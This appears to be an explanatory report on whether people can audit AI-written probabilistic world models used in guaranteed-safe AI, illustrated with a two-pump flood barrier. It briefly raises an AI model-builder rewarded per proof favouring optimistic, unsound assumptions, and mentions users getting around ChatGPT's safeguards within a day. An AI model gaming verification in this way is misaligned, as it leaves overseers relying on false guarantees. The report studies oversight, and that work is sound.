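# Human auditability of AI-built probabilistic world models

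## What is an AI-built probabilistic world model?

A world model predicts what happens in some environment, including the effects of an agent's actions. A probabilistic world model attaches a probability to each prediction. Engineers and scientists have long built such models by hand, for example for aircraft controllers, epidemics and particle collisions. AI systems, mostly large language models, now write them too, usually as computer programs. Human auditability is how well people can inspect such a program and decide whether its assumptions are good enough for its intended use.

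Much of the interest in the subject comes from a family of proposals called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped them under that name. They aim to prove that an AI system is safe relative to a world model, so an error in the model carries over into the proof.

### Two pumps as a program

A flood barrier has two pumps. In each storm each pump fails with probability 0.01, independently of the other, and a flood follows if both fail. As a program:

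```
pump_a_fails = sample(Bernoulli(0.01))
pump_b_fails = sample(Bernoulli(0.01))
flood = pump_a_fails and pump_b_fails
return flood
```

`Bernoulli(0.01)` is a biased coin that comes up "true" with probability 0.01, and `sample` tosses it. The first line determines whether pump A fails in this storm. The second line does the same for pump B with a new toss, and because it doesn't refer to pump A, the two failures are independent. The third line produces a flood exactly when both pumps fail, with no further randomness. The last line returns the result.

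Each run of the program simulates one storm. The probability that neither pump fails is 0.9801, that exactly one fails is 0.0198, and that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one storm in ten thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/*n*, then both fail with probability at most 1/*n*².

These lines are a generative model, which describes how data could have arisen and gives each possible outcome a probability. A probabilistic program is a generative model written as code that also supports conditioning, which means the programmer can state that some quantity took a certain value and the system works out the probabilities of the others. Almost every programming language can draw random numbers, but *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes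 probabilistic languages by their support for conditioning. If an operator reports that pump A has just failed, conditioning on the report raises the probability of a flood from 0.0001 to 0.01.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In practice, nobody knows that the failure rate is 0.01. Engineers have a rough expectation and a maintenance log, so the next version of the model treats the rate as unknown and learns it from the log.

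```
rate = sample(Beta(1, 99))
for failed in past_pump_runs:
    observe(Bernoulli(rate), failed)
pump_a_fails = sample(Bernoulli(rate))
pump_b_fails = sample(Bernoulli(rate))
return pump_a_fails and pump_b_fails
```

Here `rate` is a latent variable, which means that people can't observe it directly and only see whether pumps run or fail. The first line gives the rate's prior, the probabilities of its possible values before the model uses any data. `Beta(1, 99)` is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.01, and it gives only about a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 0.03.

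The `observe` line conditions on the log, one pump run at a time. It brings in the likelihood, which is the probability that a given rate would assign to the data. For *k* failures in *n* runs, a rate *r* has likelihood *r*^*k* (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*). Bayes' rule then combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities of the possible rates after taking the data into account:

posterior(*r*) = likelihood(*r*) × prior(*r*) / probability of the data

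Suppose the log covers 200 pump runs with 3 failures. Adding the failures to the prior's first number and the successes to its second gives the posterior, `Beta(4, 296)`. Its average is 4/300, or about 0.0133, which lies between the prior's average of 0.01 and the log's failure rate of 3/200 = 0.015.

The probability of a flood in the next storm is now 4/300 × 5/301, or about 0.00022. This is a little more than the square of 0.0133 because the pumps are independent only when the rate is fixed. While the rate is uncertain, a failure of pump A is evidence that the rate is high, so the second factor is larger than the first.

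The pump example is unusual because its posterior has a simple formula. As van de Meent and colleagues explain, the denominator in Bayes' rule usually has no such formula because it sums over every possible value of every latent variable, so most systems approximate the posterior by drawing samples from it. This is convenient for the author, who writes the model and leaves the inference to the software. However, *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) argues that the usual way of conditioning in the major languages, Gen, Pyro and Stan, can yield ill-defined programs when it relies on probability densities, which describe continuous measurements. Yes-or-no outcomes like a pump failure have ordinary probabilities and do not need densities.

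### How a language model writes one

A language model builds such a program by proposing, fitting, criticising and revising, a cycle that statisticians call Box's Loop. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024), a language model acts as both modeller and critic. In each round, the modeller receives the dataset, a written description of it and the best programs so far, and writes several new candidates. Standard software fits each candidate to the data and scores how well it predicts data points left out of the fit. The critic then receives the leading programs, their scores, and the means and variances of the data that the fitted programs would generate. Its task resembles a posterior predictive check, in which a statistician simulates data from a fitted model and looks for differences from the real data. (For the pumps, the statistician would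 simulate many logs of 200 runs and check whether three failures is a typical count.) The critic writes its objections in plain language, and the next round's prompt includes them.

On real datasets, the resulting programs matched those written by human experts. Later systems are simpler. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent 56 lines of instructions and let it edit a model in the Stan language, run it, and keep or revert each change. The agent used its score on hidden test data and warnings from the sampling software to guide its changes. It stopped after three attempts in a row without improvement, or after 20 attempts in total. The builder doesn't have to be a language model. *Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, 2026) uses a random search over possible programs to find short ones that describe tree-shaped data.

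A probabilistic program can run without errors and return numbers even when its model is badly chosen. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) therefore describes a clean run as falsely reassuring for these programs, though in ordinary software it is some evidence that the code works.

### From a dataset to a world

Both pump programs are models of a dataset. They summarise past storms and forecast the next one, assuming everyone carries on as before. A world model also has to predict what would happen if people acted differently, and a model that summarises the past well can get those predictions badly wrong.

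Suppose that before any storm each pump has a one-in-five chance of being worn, and that the crew services only the worn pumps. A worn pump fails with probability 0.03 after servicing and would fail with probability 0.05 without it. A sound pump fails with probability 0.005. The average failure probability is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.01, so the first program describes the barrier correctly. Someone then adds a column for servicing and fits a new model, which correctly shows that serviced pumps fail six times as often as unserviced ones. Anyone who concluded that servicing causes failures would cancel it and expect a failure rate of 0.005. The actual rate would be 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.014, and there would be nearly twice as many floods as before.

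A program that gets this right takes the action as an input:

```
def pump_fails(service_worn):
    worn = sample(Bernoulli(0.2))
    if not worn:
        rate = 0.005
    elif service_worn:
        rate = 0.03
    else:
        rate = 0.05
    return sample(Bernoulli(rate))

def storm(service_worn):
    return pump_fails(service_worn) and pump_fails(service_worn)
```

The literature on world models makes much the same distinction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines an action-conditioned model as one that gives the probability of the next observation from the history so far and the current action. A model that leaves out the action averages over whatever behaviour is in the data, as the figure of 0.01 averages over the crew's habits. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes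 under intervention, not just how observations vary together.

Adding an action column is not enough to achieve this, as the servicing example shows. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) also requires that the data cover the actions in question and that there be a valid argument that the association is causal. The pump log does not meet the first requirement. Every worn pump in it was serviced, so it contains no evidence for the 0.05 in the program. That number has to come from an experiment, an engineer's knowledge or a guess.

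The system in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) keeps a pool of candidate mechanisms and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It uses a language model to propose new candidates only when none in the pool fits well enough. Murphy tested it on enzyme reactions, blood glucose and a simulated neuron, where each candidate is a handful of equations. A model of a whole environment, such as a power grid with its operators and customers, would be far larger.

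### The three parts of a safety guarantee

Suppose an AI system decides when to service the pumps. As Dalrymple and colleagues define it, guaranteed-safe AI requires three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world; here it is the last program. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. For the barrier, it requires the probability of a flood to stay below 0.001 per storm. That limit is for society to set, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have it do so through collective deliberation. The verifier establishes that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

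With two pumps, the verifier only has to check the worst case. Servicing never raises a failure rate in the program, so the worst case is that the AI system services nothing. Each pump then fails with probability 0.014, and a flood has probability 0.014² = 0.000196, about a fifth of the limit. The guarantee holds whatever the AI system decides, and nobody has to look inside the AI system to establish it. Cases are harder to enumerate in larger systems. Verifiers for those range from standard test suites, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider too weak, to sound upper bounds on the probability of failure and formal proofs.

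The verifier takes the 0.2, the 0.05 and the independence of the pumps as given. They belong to the trust base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. Ammann directs a programme on AI-assisted modelling and verification funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she expects the trust base to consist increasingly of specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and she wants people to audit those parts. Dalrymple and colleagues include auditing in their scale for world models, which runs from 0 (no model) to 5. A black-box simulator is at level 1. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit them, and level 3 requires models "fully audited by human domain experts".

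### What an audit is

In this report, an audit is an inspection by people, with or without tools, to decide whether a model's assumptions are acceptable for its use. In AI policy, the word also commonly means third-party verification of what AI companies claim about their safety and security, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Trager and colleagues, 2026). That kind of audit examines a company and its systems, while the kind discussed here examines a single model.

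Testing a model means comparing its predictions with what happened, whereas auditing it means checking whether the reasons built into it are sound. The model with the servicing column would pass any test against the crew's log, because its two failure rates are accurate. An auditor who knew why the crew serviced some pumps and not others would reject it as a guide to scheduling maintenance. Bank supervisors in the United States also separate the two activities. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) jointly with two other agencies in April. The version from one of them, the OCC (2026), lists the validation of "conceptual soundness" separately from the analysis of outcomes, and it excludes generative and agentic AI.

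Auditing also differs from interpreting a neural network, which means working out what the network's internal numbers compute. A language model may have written the pump program, but the auditor reads the program and doesn't need to examine the language model's internals. Stanek and Murali illustrate the difference with a recursive program of a few lines that a person can understand by reading it. They note that a neural network could fit the same data, but its weights would reveal little about the structure.

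Besides the program, an auditor may ask for three kinds of record. The first lists the modelling choices that the data did not force, such as giving both pumps the same failure rate or treating all storms alike. The second gives the source of each prior. `Beta(1, 99)` might come from the manufacturer's tests, a survey of similar barriers, or a language model's estimate of a typical pump failure rate, and the code would be identical in all three cases. The third is the revision history, which covers every version the builder tried, what changed and why, and what it rejected. Dürr's agent already produces a simple form of this history, because its instructions require it to note the change and the rationale each time it evaluates a model.

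## Why do people need to inspect the model?

People who understand the system need to inspect the model because two other checks could miss a dangerous mistake. A computer can check the verifier's proof, and engineers can compare the model's predictions with what happens at the barrier. Both checks are useful and take less expert time than an audit, but the pump program could pass both while wrongly treating the two pumps as independent.

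### What a proof takes for granted

The guarantee for the flood barrier is that the probability of a flood stays below 0.001 per storm if storms, pumps and crew behave as the program describes. A proof checker, which is software that goes through a proof step by step, can confirm that the conclusion follows from this condition. It can't confirm that the condition holds, because that depends on the actual barrier, which the checker has no access to.

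People can rely on the checker without following the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one. An AI system can therefore search for the proof by methods that nobody understands, as long as it supplies a certificate detailed enough for a simple program to check. They estimate that this program would need a few hundred lines of human-written code.

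The checker is only a small part of the trust base. The barrier's guarantee also depends on the safety specification, the computers that run the AI system, and the world model. A mistake in any of these can make the guarantee fail even if the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. These attacks worked without any flaw in the proofs because the hardware did not behave as the proofs assumed.

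The world model is part of the statement that the verifier proves. David Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme gives an example specification. The probability that someone is harmed with the AI system in control, but would not have been harmed if it had done nothing, must be below 1 in 10,000. The formula compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI system acting and one with it doing nothing. If someone edits the world model, the meaning of the formula changes and the old proof no longer applies.

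For this reason the thesis calls the world model "a root of trust" that teams of humans must audit. In its proposed workflow, AI assistants suggest changes to the model after talking to scientists or reading papers and data, and people review every change. Formally verified software checks the proofs. The programme has since changed course with the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* from ARIA, the agency that funds it.

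### Statement and proof in the Riemann hypothesis

A recent mathematical proof shows how much checking machines can take over, and the limits of that checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

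They gave four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Only the vetting of the statement required anyone to think about what the mathematics meant.

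We also have to trust the checkers, and they have had faults. Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel accepts it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs found in the kernel and other checkers spiked in 2026, as AI models became good at looking for them. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with its own formal proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, that proof establishes, relative to set theory, that the checker cannot accept a false proof. So machines can also do much of the work of checking the checkers.

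People can rely on Lean to check a proof, but they have to check for themselves that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It says that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n*. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly. Other statements take far longer to check because they rely on definitions that aren't in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked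 the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are among the hardest.

The same post says the proof's success is the best evidence that this statement is correct. This reasoning is sensible because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and a false theorem has no proof. Mathematicians therefore get some protection against errors in their statements without reading every line.

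A world model lacks this protection. The program with independent pumps consistently describes an imaginary barrier, and the flood limit holds for that barrier. If the program included a common cause of failure, the limit might no longer hold and the verifier would find no proof. Optimistic errors thus make a proof easier to obtain, so a successful proof is no evidence that the model is right. It could even be a reason for suspicion if the AI system that wrote the model earned a reward for each successful proof.

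A closer parallel in mathematics is a correct proof of the wrong statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would overestimate what the computer had checked.

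The amount of reading also differs. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to examine a statement and its definitions, and could leave 17 million lines to software. Every line of a world model is a premise, so people would have to examine all 10,000 lines of a 10,000-line model. In the two-pump program, the premises include the 0.01 and the absence of pump A from the line for pump B. Mathematicians sometimes face a similar burden (Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions), but they can check a definition once and reuse it in every later theorem, whereas a model of a pump house can become wrong when an electrician changes the wiring.

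### Testing the pumps against their log

If a proof can't show that the model is correct, perhaps data can. Suppose both pumps draw power from one supply, which fails in one storm out of 200, and each pump can also fail on its own.

```
power_fails = sample(Bernoulli(0.005))
pump_a_fails = power_fails or sample(Bernoulli(0.005025))
pump_b_fails = power_fails or sample(Bernoulli(0.005025))
return pump_a_fails and pump_b_fails
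```

Pump A fails if the power fails, or if the power holds and the pump breaks down. The probability of this is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025, which is 0.01, as before. Both pumps fail if the power fails, or if the power holds and both break down separately. The probability of this is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025², or about 0.005.

| What happens in one storm | Independent pumps | Shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
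| Pump A fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neither pump fails | 0.9801 | 0.9850 |
| Exactly one pump fails | 0.0198 | 0.00995 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |

A flood is 50 times as likely with the shared supply as without it, and five times as likely as the specification allows. The learning program in the previous section could never detect the difference, because it reads the maintenance log one pump run at a time, and any single run fails with probability 0.01 with or without the shared supply. Testing the model on a hidden part of the log would not help, since both versions predict each hidden run equally well.

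The engineers would do better to record which runs belong to the same storm and look for storms in which both pumps failed. Even then, if the pumps share a supply, the chance of seeing no such storm in 100 is 0.994975^100, or about 60%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need about 595 storms. At ten storms a year, that would take about 60 years, and when both pumps fail in a storm, there is a flood.

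Storms in which exactly one pump fails also carry some information, because they are twice as common when the pumps are independent. Consider a record of 100 storms in which one pump failed on two occasions and both pumps never failed together. This is roughly what independent pumps would produce. The record is about 2.4 times as probable under independence as under a shared supply:

(0.0198 / 0.00995)² × (0.9801 / 0.9850)^98 ≈ 2.4

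An engineer who began with even odds would now give the shared supply a probability of 29%. Averaged over the two possibilities, the probability of a flood in the next storm is 0.71 × 0.0001 + 0.29 × 0.005, or about 0.0015. This is still above the limit of 0.001, so a hundred storms without a flood are not enough to support the guarantee.

According to the programme's first thesis, testing an AI system can likewise reveal a safety problem, but a test that finds nothing gives very little confidence that there is none. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

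Someone who asked where the pumps get their electricity could settle the matter much faster by looking at the wiring, or by switching off the supply on a dry day and seeing whether both pumps stop. Switching off the supply is also a very good test, but nobody would see a reason to run it from the log alone. They would have to read the program and notice that it has no line for power.

### Six levels of world model

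Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on their scale by how much safety each kind would provide if people succeeded in building it. The right-hand column below adds what people would still have to check for each kind.

| Level | World model | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI system's design | No stated assumptions to check |
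| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generative model of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have written |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, which AI may have helped to write | The whole model |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The physical laws, and facts about the starting conditions |
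| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

A probabilistic causal model is a program that predicts the effects of actions, like the one with `service_worn` as an input. At Level 2 the machine has learned a probability distribution over many such programs, possibly far more than anyone could read. An auditor can still test that distribution with outside models, such as those in the scientific literature. For the barrier, an engineer would write the program with the shared supply and check how much probability the machine gives it. A probability of one in a billion would be alarming in a building with a single power cable. This test takes little effort, but it only covers mechanisms that somebody has thought of and written down. If no engineer thinks of the power supply, the test won't reveal that the machine has neglected it.

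The full audit at Level 3 is much more work. If the world model is a distribution over several programs, the experts have to judge the weights as well as the programs. Suppose the barrier's model consists of the independent program and the shared-supply program. Both are easy to read, and an expert may find both plausible. But the barrier meets its specification, an average flood probability below 0.001, only if the weight of the shared-supply program is below about 18%.

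Physics doesn't remove the need for judgement at Level 4. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that includes every behaviour the detailed model allows, and a computer can check a proof that an abstraction is sound. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a given molecule is toxic to humans. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which have to come from observation. They also expect a single system to mix levels, with stronger models for its sensors and other engineered parts and weaker ones for its interactions with people.

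The proposal allows for a world model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a specification covers *n* steps, and someone proves that an AI system meets it relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Even with an ε of 0.001, this bound is only 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, over 1,000 steps. Raising it to 0.95 would require an ε of about 0.00005.

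The 0.37 is a lower bound, since an AI system can act safely by luck even when its model is wrong. Finding ε is harder, because the proof takes the model as given and so can't supply it, and the log can supply it only for errors common enough to appear there.

The formula best suits errors that arise afresh at each step, such as a storm of a kind that the model doesn't cover. If the model omits a power supply, it is wrong in the first storm and in every later one. The useful number is then a single probability that the model has left out a common cause, and running the barrier for longer doesn't change whether it has. Someone has to estimate that probability from knowledge of pump houses.

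### Trust in opaque simulations

Scientists already trust simulations that nobody can check step by step, and some philosophers argue that this trust is justified. The debate starts from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), which calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limitations make it impossible for the person to know all of this. Humphreys considers most computer simulations essentially opaque because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

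Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept this but deny that it undermines trust. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup more likely than a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine does. Under Durán and Formanek's version, called computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they can't follow its calculations. On the simplest reading, this would allow people to trust a world model with a long record of good predictions without auditing it.

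Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability, and a simulation's history of successes and failures is only one. Another is verification and validation, which means checking that the software solves the intended equations and that its results match observations. A third is robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see which results they share. The last is expert knowledge, including experts' approval of the simulation's assumptions. Each source must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot tell where this chain of justification ends.

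One example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represents individual people and their contacts, and the other divides the country into connected populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is good evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how each model represents contacts. They differed by 5 to 10% on the share of people infected, which the modellers traced to the second simulation's simpler treatment of contacts. The agreement on timing is no evidence that the starting conditions were right, because both simulations used the same ones. Similarly, ten pump models that all leave out the power supply would agree that a flood has a probability of 0.0001.

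Durán (2025) goes further in his later work *Beyond transparency*, writing that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to classify ID photos as criminal or non-criminal, with an accuracy he puts at about 95%. When the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found real patterns in the photos. Durán still holds that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because the network classifies them as one, since facial features alone are no basis for that belief. He objects to the assumption behind the classifier, so his objection would stand however many photos the network got right. An auditor would object to the model with the servicing column on similar grounds.

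Some critics of computational reliabilism would ask for still more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) describes an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that ordinary statistics can't characterise errors in software. A program can fail on a path that testers didn't sample even if it works on all the paths they did, and typical scientific software has too many paths to test them all. The encyclopedia also reports Ramón Alvarado's view that opacity matters most to someone who needs to know how a system fails. Knowing how often each pump fails was of little use for predicting floods without knowing whether the pumps fail for the same reason.

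Much of the apparent conflict with auditing disappears because the opaque process Humphreys was writing about is the computation that leads from a model to its output. In a probabilistic program, that computation may involve millions of random draws, and no auditor should try to follow them. The reliabilist answer is a good one here. Engineers can run the sampling software on problems with known answers, such as the pump posterior `Beta(4, 296)`, and trust it on similar problems if it gets those right. The program that goes into the computation is separate from it and may be only a few lines long, and people can read it.

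An audit also provides something close to expert approval of a model's assumptions, which Durán and Formanek count as a source of reliability. They consider such approval weak by itself, because an expert's opinions can be idiosyncratic, and they usually give more weight to verification and validation. But they make an exception where data are scarce. In climate science, they write, some simulations are justified largely by expert knowledge. Flood data are similarly scarce for a barrier that has never flooded.

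### When a track record is enough

People can judge some models almost entirely by their track record. Suppose a model forecasts how much water the pumps will move each day. Engineers can check the forecast against a meter every evening, and a poor forecast wastes some electricity. After a year they have 365 comparisons, which is plenty to decide whether the model is good enough for planning the electricity bill. They lose very little by not inspecting how the model works.

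Rare outcomes require much longer records. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. For the barrier's limit of 0.001 per storm, that is about 3,000 storms, or 300 years at ten storms a year. A limit of 1 in 10,000, like the one in the first Safeguarded AI thesis, would take ten times as long. Engineers sometimes shorten the wait by testing components separately, as they could with each pump, but such tests don't measure the risk that a shared cause makes several components fail together.

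A long record also has to come from conditions like those in which people will use the model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They would conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but only on the same kinds of road and with the same behaviour from other drivers. If people learn that these cars always give way and start to drive more aggressively around them, the record may no longer apply. Durán and Formanek similarly warn about applying a method that has worked in one field to a completely different one.

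Guaranteed-safe AI is meant for cases in which harms are rare and the AI system's own decisions change the conditions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which extends computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI systems, describes reliability as giving "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that new information can override. A new maintenance schedule is such information. An AI system in charge of the barrier might save money by sending one technician to service both pumps on the same morning, with seals from the same batch. If the batch is faulty, both pumps fail in the next storm. The log would contain no warning of this, because the crew had always serviced the pumps on different days.

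## What can a person learn by reading the program?

A reader can learn from a probabilistic program which quantities the model includes, which depend on each other, and what probabilities it gives them. The effort this takes depends on how the program is written, and one program can be much harder to check than another that defines exactly the same probabilities.

### Names, units and modules

The following program does the same as the barrier program that learns from the maintenance log, but without the names:

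```
x = sample(Beta(1, 99))
for d in D:
    observe(Bernoulli(x), d)
return sample(Bernoulli(x)) and sample(Bernoulli(x))
```

Both versions give the same results, but a pump engineer can do very little with this one. In the original, the engineer could see from the name `rate` that `Beta(1, 99)` was a claim about how often pumps fail, and could judge whether it was plausible. In a readable program, latent variables correspond to things in the world and are named after them.

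Even `rate` is a poor name, because it leaves out the unit. The loop estimates the probability of failure per pump run, but the last line uses it as the probability of failure per storm. The two are equal only if each pump starts once per storm. Suppose each pump starts five times, fails with probability 0.01 per run, and stays broken once it fails. It then fails during the storm with probability 1 − 0.99^5, or about 0.049. Both pumps fail with probability 0.0024, more than twice the safety specification's limit of 0.001. A reader would have a good chance of noticing the mismatch if the variable were named `failure_prob_per_run`.

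Small modules also help, because a reader can check a function once and rely on it wherever the program calls it. The program for deciding when to service the pumps has one function, `pump_fails`, which it calls once for each pump. But each call draws `worn` separately, so the program assumes that wear in one pump is unrelated to wear in the other. If the crew installed both pumps on the same day, the pumps probably wear out together. Moving the `worn` line out of the function, so that both pumps share one draw, raises the probability of a flood without servicing from 0.000196 to 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.8 × 0.005² = 0.00052. A reader who checks only the function will miss the assumption, since the function is correct for a single pump.

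### The graph and its missing arrow

A dependency graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly. A reader can draw it by going through the program line by line, with an arrow from every variable on the right-hand side to the variable on the left. The original two-pump program gives this graph:

```
pump_a_fails ──> flood <── pump_b_fails
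```

The version with a shared power supply gives this one:

```
              ┌──> pump_a_fails ──┐
power_fails ──┤                   ├──> flood
              └──> pump_b_fails ──┘
```

A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because an arrow allows a dependence that may be tiny, while a missing arrow rules out any direct dependence. In the original graph, no arrow joins the two pumps and no other variable has arrows to both, so the model treats their failures as independent in every storm. An auditor should therefore spend at least as much time on the missing arrows as on the arrows, and ask what could connect each pair of variables that has no arrow between them. A graph with 20 variables has 190 pairs to consider.

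A reader can see missing links only between variables that are in the graph. The graph makes it obvious where to ask what is missing, but the power supply is not a node in the original graph, so the reader needs some knowledge of pump houses to think of it.

The graph also doesn't show how strong a dependence is. If we replace `power_fails` with `rate`, we get the graph of the program that learns from the log, which has the same shape. But uncertainty about the rate makes a flood only about 1.25 times as likely as it would be if the two failures were independent and occurred at the average rate, while the shared supply makes it 50 times as likely.

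More detailed drawings help somewhat. *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (Taka, Stein and Williamson, 2022) compares several kinds. A plain Bayesian network shows only names and arrows. The graphs drawn automatically by the PyMC3 language also name each distribution, and Kruschke-style diagrams add a small picture of each distribution's shape and label which parameter each arrow sets. In all of these, the reader still has to work out the strength and direction of an effect from the mathematics, which gets harder when the two variables are several steps apart. More detail also makes a large graph harder to take in.

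### Two kinds of machine-built program

Dürr's AutoStan agent, which edits a Stan model and keeps the changes that improve its score, produces programs with explicit assumptions. In one test it received 500 data points scattered around a wavy curve, about 6% of them extreme outliers. It began with a straight line and ended with a sine wave plus a line, a noise level that varies along the curve, and a separate component for outliers:

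*y* ~ (1 − *w*) × Normal(*μ*(*x*), *σ*(*x*)) + *w* × Normal(*μ*(*x*), 10)

Most points scatter around the curve *μ*(*x*) with standard deviation *σ*(*x*), and the remaining share *w* scatters around the same curve with standard deviation 10. The fitted *w* was about 6%, close to the true value. On hidden test data, the model scored 1.23 and TabPFN, a pre-trained neural network for tabular data, scored 1.25 (lower is better). Dürr considers interpretability the main advantage, because the program exposes every assumption, while TabPFN gives predictions without an explanation.

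The outlier component shows how reading the program can reveal an error. The program models outliers with a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, which puts about 68% of them within 10 units of the curve. In the process that generated the data, outliers lay 10 to 15 units away, so almost none were within 10 units. Someone who knew how the measuring instrument goes wrong could object as soon as they read that line. The score could hardly have revealed the error, because the test data contained no outliers.

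In another test, the data came from 15 groups, each with its own straight line. The agent gave the lines a bend at *x* = 0, and the score improved. Dürr attributes the improvement to repeated tuning against the same test set, and says that a human reviewer can always check whether such a change reflects real insight. This seems too optimistic. The bend is easy to find in the code, but Dürr had given the variables neutral names, so a reader could not judge whether a bend at zero makes sense. It might if *x* were a temperature in degrees Celsius.

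On the Stan users' forum, Aki warned that fully automatic modelling can overfit and lose explainability when its components are not well informed, and mentioned mixture models as the usual case. Dürr replied that hidden test data might reduce the overfitting, but that "explainability is a harder problem". His paper suggests that people who can't read Stan fluently could ask the agent to describe the model in words. But they would then be checking the description, and they are the people least able to notice a mistake in it.

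A short program can also let a reader establish something about every possible output. The search in Stanek and Murali's *Stochastic Summaries* can start from programs such as this one, which generates lists of numbers:

```
define sorted(l, h) =
  if bern p1 then Nil
  else let x = min(l + geom p2, h) in
    Cons(x, sorted(x, h))
```

Here `l` and `h` are the lowest and highest numbers allowed, `bern p1` is a biased coin, and `geom p2` is a random whole number from zero upwards. With probability `p1` the list ends (`Nil`). Otherwise the program draws a number `x` between `l` and `h`, puts it at the front (`Cons`), and generates the rest of the list with `x` as the new lower limit. Each number is therefore at least as large as the one before it. A reader can prove this from the code for all of the infinitely many lists the program can produce, whereas no finite number of sample lists could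 prove it. If one letter changed and the last line called `sorted(l, h)`, the numbers would come in no particular order.

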